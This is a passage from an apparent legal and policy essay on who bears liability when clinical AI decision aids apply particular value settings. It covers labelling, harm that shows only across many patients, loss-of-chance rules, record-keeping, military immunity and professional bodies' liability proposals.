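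Basu's experiment was partly an attempt to find out what to print on such a label. When the patient had stated no preference, GPT-5.2 scored 4 on his five-point scale of aggressiveness for a heart case and 3 for a cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 2 on both. GPT-5.2's average of 3.5 would describe neither of its recommendations. Basu concludes that labels must be specific to an area of medicine. Even that may be too coarse, because he used only one case from each area, and the models might have scored quite differently on another heart case.

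An aid with adjustable values would also need a new label whenever the hospital changed the setting. According to Basu, the symposium concluded that no existing organisation has the combined AI, clinical and ethical expertise to run such a scheme. Having the model write its own label looks cheaper, but an outside tester would be safer because models described their own priorities poorly in Yamin and colleagues' May study. Basu tried something close to self-labelling by making GPT-5.2 disclose its default priorities before and after it read the patient's preferences. In the one case he used, the model's recommendation moved in the predicted direction for five of eight preferences with these disclosures, compared with four without them, which could easily be chance.

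Labels also have a legal drawback. They could strengthen the developer's defence and leave Dr B more exposed, without giving the family a new claim. A developer that prints "favours long trials of treatment" has given a warning, and omitting it might have made the aid defective. A doctor who has read the warning can no longer claim not to have known. The label would help the family most if it were wrong, because they could then compare what the developer or hospital had promised with what the aid did, and would not have to persuade a court that one set of values was better than another.

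The label would help mainly before any harm occurred. Dr B might ask what the aid would have recommended with a different profile, and the daughter, if someone could reach her, might ask why her mother's treatment should follow Dr A's views. These questions would reduce the active responsibility gap, but the culpability gap would remain if everyone read the label and still chose full treatment.

### Harm that shows only across many patients

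Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals use an aid to treat 10,000 patients. Under one setting, 400 of them would suffer a particular serious harm, and under another, 500 would. The hospitals use the second setting, so 100 people suffer the harm because of it, but nobody can tell which 100. For each of the 500, there is a 20% chance (100 ÷ 500) that the setting caused their harm. A court normally requires a probability of more than 50%, so all 500 claims fail.

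The 20% figure holds only if the second setting harms everyone the first would have harmed. If it spared 60 of the original 400, it must have harmed 160 new people to reach 500, and each claimant's chance of being one of those 160 would be 32% (160 ÷ 500). Changing a value setting probably moves harm from some patients to others in this way, but 32% is still not enough.

One of Agyei's documented cases is a real harm of this kind, caused by an algorithm that selected American patients for extra help with complex health needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm ranked Black patients too low. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share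 of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient who missed out could not have discovered the problem from their own records.

One possible remedy is a loss-of-chance rule, which lets patients claim for a reduced chance of a better outcome without proving that the outcome would probably have been better. In Herskovits v Group Health (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had allegedly cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Washington's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead although he would probably have died anyway. About half of American states accept some version of the rule. The House of Lords refused to adopt it in Gregg v Scott (2005), in which a delayed diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Lord Hoffmann thought the change would have "enormous consequences" for insurers and the NHS and should be left to Parliament.

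Even where the rule exists, it might pay very little here. In Matsuyama v Birnbaum (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts subtracted the patient's chance after the negligence from the chance before it, then multiplied full damages by the difference. In the invented figures, the chance of avoiding the harm falls by one percentage point, from 96% to 95%. If each patient's full loss is $100,000, the setting has caused 100 people $10 million of loss in total. The rules would compensate the 500 as follows.

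| Rule | Each of the 500 receives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | $0 |
| Massachusetts loss-of-chance formula | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Payment in proportion to the 20% probability | $20,000 | $10 million |

Only the last rule makes the hospitals pay for the harm they caused. It gives $20,000 each to 500 people, although the setting harmed only 100 of them, who each lost $100,000. Every version also requires a breach of duty, so if both settings fall within responsible opinion, the family's claim fails before any compensation is calculated.

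A decision aid offers better evidence than most medical statistics, because experts can rerun it. Suppose they rerun all 10,000 cases and find that the choice of setting changes the recommendation for only 800 patients, of whom 150 suffered the harm. Suppose also that, judging by similar patients elsewhere, about 50 of those 800 would have suffered it under the other setting. If the setting affects patients only through the recommendation, all 100 extra harms must be among these 800 patients. For each of the 150, there is then a 67% chance (100 ÷ 150) that the setting caused the harm, so each could satisfy the ordinary test. The other 350 harmed patients have no claim based on the setting, because it didn't change their recommendations. Experts can do this analysis only if the hospitals kept the patients' data, the model and the settings.

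Regulators could look for the pattern without waiting for a lawsuit, but they would need to combine data from many hospitals. A unit that treats 500 such patients a year would average 20 cases of harm under the first setting and 25 under the second, and counts of that size often vary by about five by chance. In two groups of 10,000 similar patients, a difference between 400 and 500 cases would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

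Existing systems for reporting individual incidents would probably miss it too, since staff have no reason to report an aid that worked as intended. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but it cannot require monitoring of an aid that is not legally a device.

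A monitor must also decide what to count. If the harm is survival with severe disability, the setting that produces 500 cases may also prevent 150 deaths, and a regulator that reported only the disabilities would leave out that benefit. Publishing both numbers shows the trade-off and lets the public and the hospitals argue about which outcome they prefer. A regulator can do more than publish where the law has already settled the question, for example if a setting gives disabled patients less treatment because it is set to give their lives less value.

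### When nobody recorded the setting

Suppose the family asks which profile was active on the night the 82-year-old arrived, and nobody knows. The menu now shows a different name, the developer has replaced the model, and the committee's minutes record only "approval of AI configuration". Harvard's Glenn Cohen told The Guardian (2025) that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI works, and that the parties "may point to one another as the party at fault". Without records, it is easier for Dr B to blame the committee, for the committee to blame an update, and for the developer to say that the hospital controlled the menu.

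The cheapest remedy is an automatic log of each value setting, with the date, the previous setting, the model version and the person who approved the change. It would use very little storage. The hospital would have to keep the log and access to the old model for at least as long as patients can sue.

English courts can encourage good records by drawing adverse inferences from missing ones, as Berz notes. But in American federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. A hospital that routinely overwrites old settings has no such intention. State courts, which hear most malpractice claims, have varying rules.

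The judge might infer from the missing log entry that the aid was set to favour aggressive treatment. Even then, the family would still have to argue that this choice was wrong, and the hospital could call experts who regard aggressive treatment as reasonable. An inference would help the family more on causation, because they cannot rerun the aid that the hospital failed to preserve.

Requiring a named person to sign for the setting would deal with the committee's divided responsibility. In England, NHS safety standards for health software offer a model. They require both the supplier and the organisation that deploys the software to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees a record of the hazards and the case for accepting them. The standards cover patient risks in general and do not mention value settings, but a hospital could list Dr A's profile as a hazard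 for patients who would prefer comfort care and have the officer explain why the unit accepted that hazard.

Elish's work suggests that the signatory could become another crumple zone. A junior safety officer who signs a form that the head of department has already approved takes on the blame without gaining any control. Someone with the power to refuse the setting should therefore sign the form, which should state what that person saw before approving it. Agyei's framework assigns duties throughout a system's life, including monitoring, investigating incidents and telling patients what happened. She presents these duties as governance proposals and does not claim that the law already imposes all of them.

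### When the responsible body cannot be sued

Records help little if the law protects everyone they identify. The clearest example is military care in the United States, where DARPA developed its triage aids. The Federal Tort Claims Act generally lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but in Feres v United States (1950) the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue for injuries that arise from activity incident to their service. One claimant had surgery in the Army, and eight months later surgeons removed from his body a 30-inch towel marked as the property of the Army's medical department. He could not sue, and another federal statute protects military doctors from personal liability for care within the scope of their duties.

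A soldier whom a medic treated late because of an aid's setting would face the same bar. People outside the Feres rule, such as soldiers' families and veterans, can normally sue over negligent care in federal hospitals, but they might also have difficulty challenging the setting. The Act exempts discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve judgment about public policy. Courts often allow claims over the treatment of an individual patient, but choosing how an aid should weigh lives against resources looks much more like policy. If that inference is right, whoever chose the setting would have stronger protection than the clinician who followed it.

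The developer may be protected too. Boyle v United Technologies (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter co-pilot who survived a crash into the sea but drowned because, according to his family, the escape hatch opened outwards against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
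- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

If the Army specified a list of target scores for the aid and the developer built it to match, this defence would fit well. If the Army accepted the developer's default, it may not have approved precise specifications. An aid that failed to follow its setting would not have conformed to the specifications, so the soldier could have a claim against the developer that would be ruled out if the aid had followed its setting.

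Congress provided a partial remedy in 2019, after a campaign by Richard Stayskal, a Green Beret whose lung cancer Army doctors had missed. Service members can now apply to the Department of Defense for compensation for malpractice by its healthcare providers. The department itself decides the claims, and applicants cannot appeal to a court. The scheme covers military hospitals and clinics but not battalion aid stations or other deployed locations, so it excludes the battlefield triage for which DARPA designed its aids. Because it covers only malpractice by healthcare providers, a soldier would also struggle to use it against an official who chose the aid's setting but treated no patients.

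British service personnel have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence since 1987, but combat immunity protects decisions made during fighting. In Smith v Ministry of Defence (2013), the UK Supreme Court read that immunity narrowly and allowed claims about equipment and training to continue, although it warned courts not to impose unrealistic duties on the armed forces. A setting that officials chose months before deployment would be further from the fighting than a medic's decision under fire, so those officials might be easier to sue in Britain than the medic. This is roughly the reverse of the American position. Injured British personnel can also claim from a compensation scheme without proving fault.

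A wounded enemy whom the aid ranked last would have the least recourse. The American Act excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat, and breaches of the Geneva Convention are mainly for states and criminal courts to pursue. The only dependable protection for this patient is to remove the unlawful setting before anyone uses the aid.

### The doctors' proposals

The most prominent American proposals come from the American Medical Association (AMA), whose members are the most likely to be blamed. In October 2026, the AMA presented its framework for clinical AI liability as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and also targets vendors' indemnity clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). *AI vendors, health systems join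 physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the argument behind the framework, which is that physicians should not have to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when they have little control over how others build and deploy it.

That argument is especially strong for value settings, which the treating doctor does not control. Dividing the duties would encourage hospitals to decide in advance who approves a setting. But it would give courts no guidance for cases where all three parties performed their duties reasonably.

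In November the Association went further, according to Bettelheim, and called for federal and state laws that would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors made by products they require doctors to use. The Greater Louisville Medical Society had made a similar case to Kentucky's state medical association in August, in *Protecting Physicians from Proprietary Clinical Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026).

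The shield could leave the 82-year-old's family worse off than they are now. Dr B used the aid as intended and would be immune. The hospital did not require Dr B to follow the aid, so the rule on required use might not cover the hospital. The developer could reply that the aid made no error, because it did what Dr A would have done. In an earlier statement on federal AI policy, the AMA asked for limits on physicians' liability "for AI errors and performance issues", but a faithful value setting is not an error or a performance issue. The November proposal on disclosure has the same weakness, since a developer could publish every limitation and accuracy figure without revealing whose priorities the aid follows.

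For a patient, the doctor is often the defendant with the clearest duty and reliable insurance. Shielding the doctor from liability is reasonable only if someone else can be held accountable, and the Alabama heart-screening case suggests that a developer may avoid liability by arguing that doctors made the final decision. A legislature could make the shield conditional, so that it protected Dr B only if the hospital or developer had accepted liability for the same harm.

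Some doctors object to the shield's premise. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article in which two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. They say AI cannot take over tasks such as weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome. These tasks mostly involve questions of value, so on their view Dr B has the weakest case for immunity when choosing between full treatment and comfort care.

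The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, has taken a stricter position. The Association's Jesse Ehrenfeld complained to Law360 that the Federation's principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools, and argued for shared liability. Cohen was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and pointed to developers as well.

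Developers can also fairly object to being held liable for every regretted outcome, at least when the hospital selects the values. A company that offers ten profiles, tests them and explains their effects has little control over which one a committee picks. Making it pay for every regretted outcome would encourage it to replace the choice with a single default, which would spread one set of values further. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that those who design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does, but that different parties are responsible in different cases. For value settings, the law could adopt the contractual split suggested earlier, making the developer responsible for fidelity and the hospital for the profile it picked. It could also make the developer responsible for its default.

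### Ruling out excuses and paying without fault

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This blocks an argument like Matthias's in court. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, blame one another, and raise other defences.

The Act would make little difference to the 82-year-old's case. Nobody needs to claim that the aid acted on its own, because the committee and Dr B can each say they made a reasonable choice. The Act would matter more if a hospital said a language model had unexpectedly developed a preference for aggressive treatment, although the hospital could still argue that it could not have foreseen this.

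Other proposals tie each party's duties to how much the system decides without a human. This approach suits errors better than value judgments. An aid that only ranks options for Dr B has little autonomy, but if it always ranks Dr A's preferred option first, it may influence who receives life support as much as a more autonomous system would. Each party's duties should therefore also depend on whether the aid trades one good against another and who set that trade-off.

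Compulsory insurance would ensure that a liable developer could pay. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that Doctronic's decision to buy malpractice cover may be a sign that technology companies expect to share liability, particularly for partly autonomous systems. But ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured is legally liable, so it would pay nothing for harm from an aid that faithfully followed a reasonable setting.

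A legislature could instead make the insurer pay first. Britain did this for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the people injured, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A crash is easy to recognise as an accident, but in the 82-year-old's case the insurer would first have to decide whether survival with severe disability was an injury caused by the aid or the result she might have chosen.

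New Zealand's no-fault system has the same difficulty. Its public accident scheme covers injuries caused by medical treatment, whether or not anyone was negligent, and in return patients generally give up the right to sue for compensation. "Treatment" includes a decision to treat or not to treat, and the failure of equipment. But the scheme excludes the ordinary consequences of treatment and harm that comes mainly from the patient's underlying illness, so it would probably not cover the disability of a patient who arrived critically ill and survived because of intensive care. It also excludes injuries that result solely from decisions about allocating resources, so it might not pay a patient who was denied the last intensive-care bed because of how an aid ranked the candidates.
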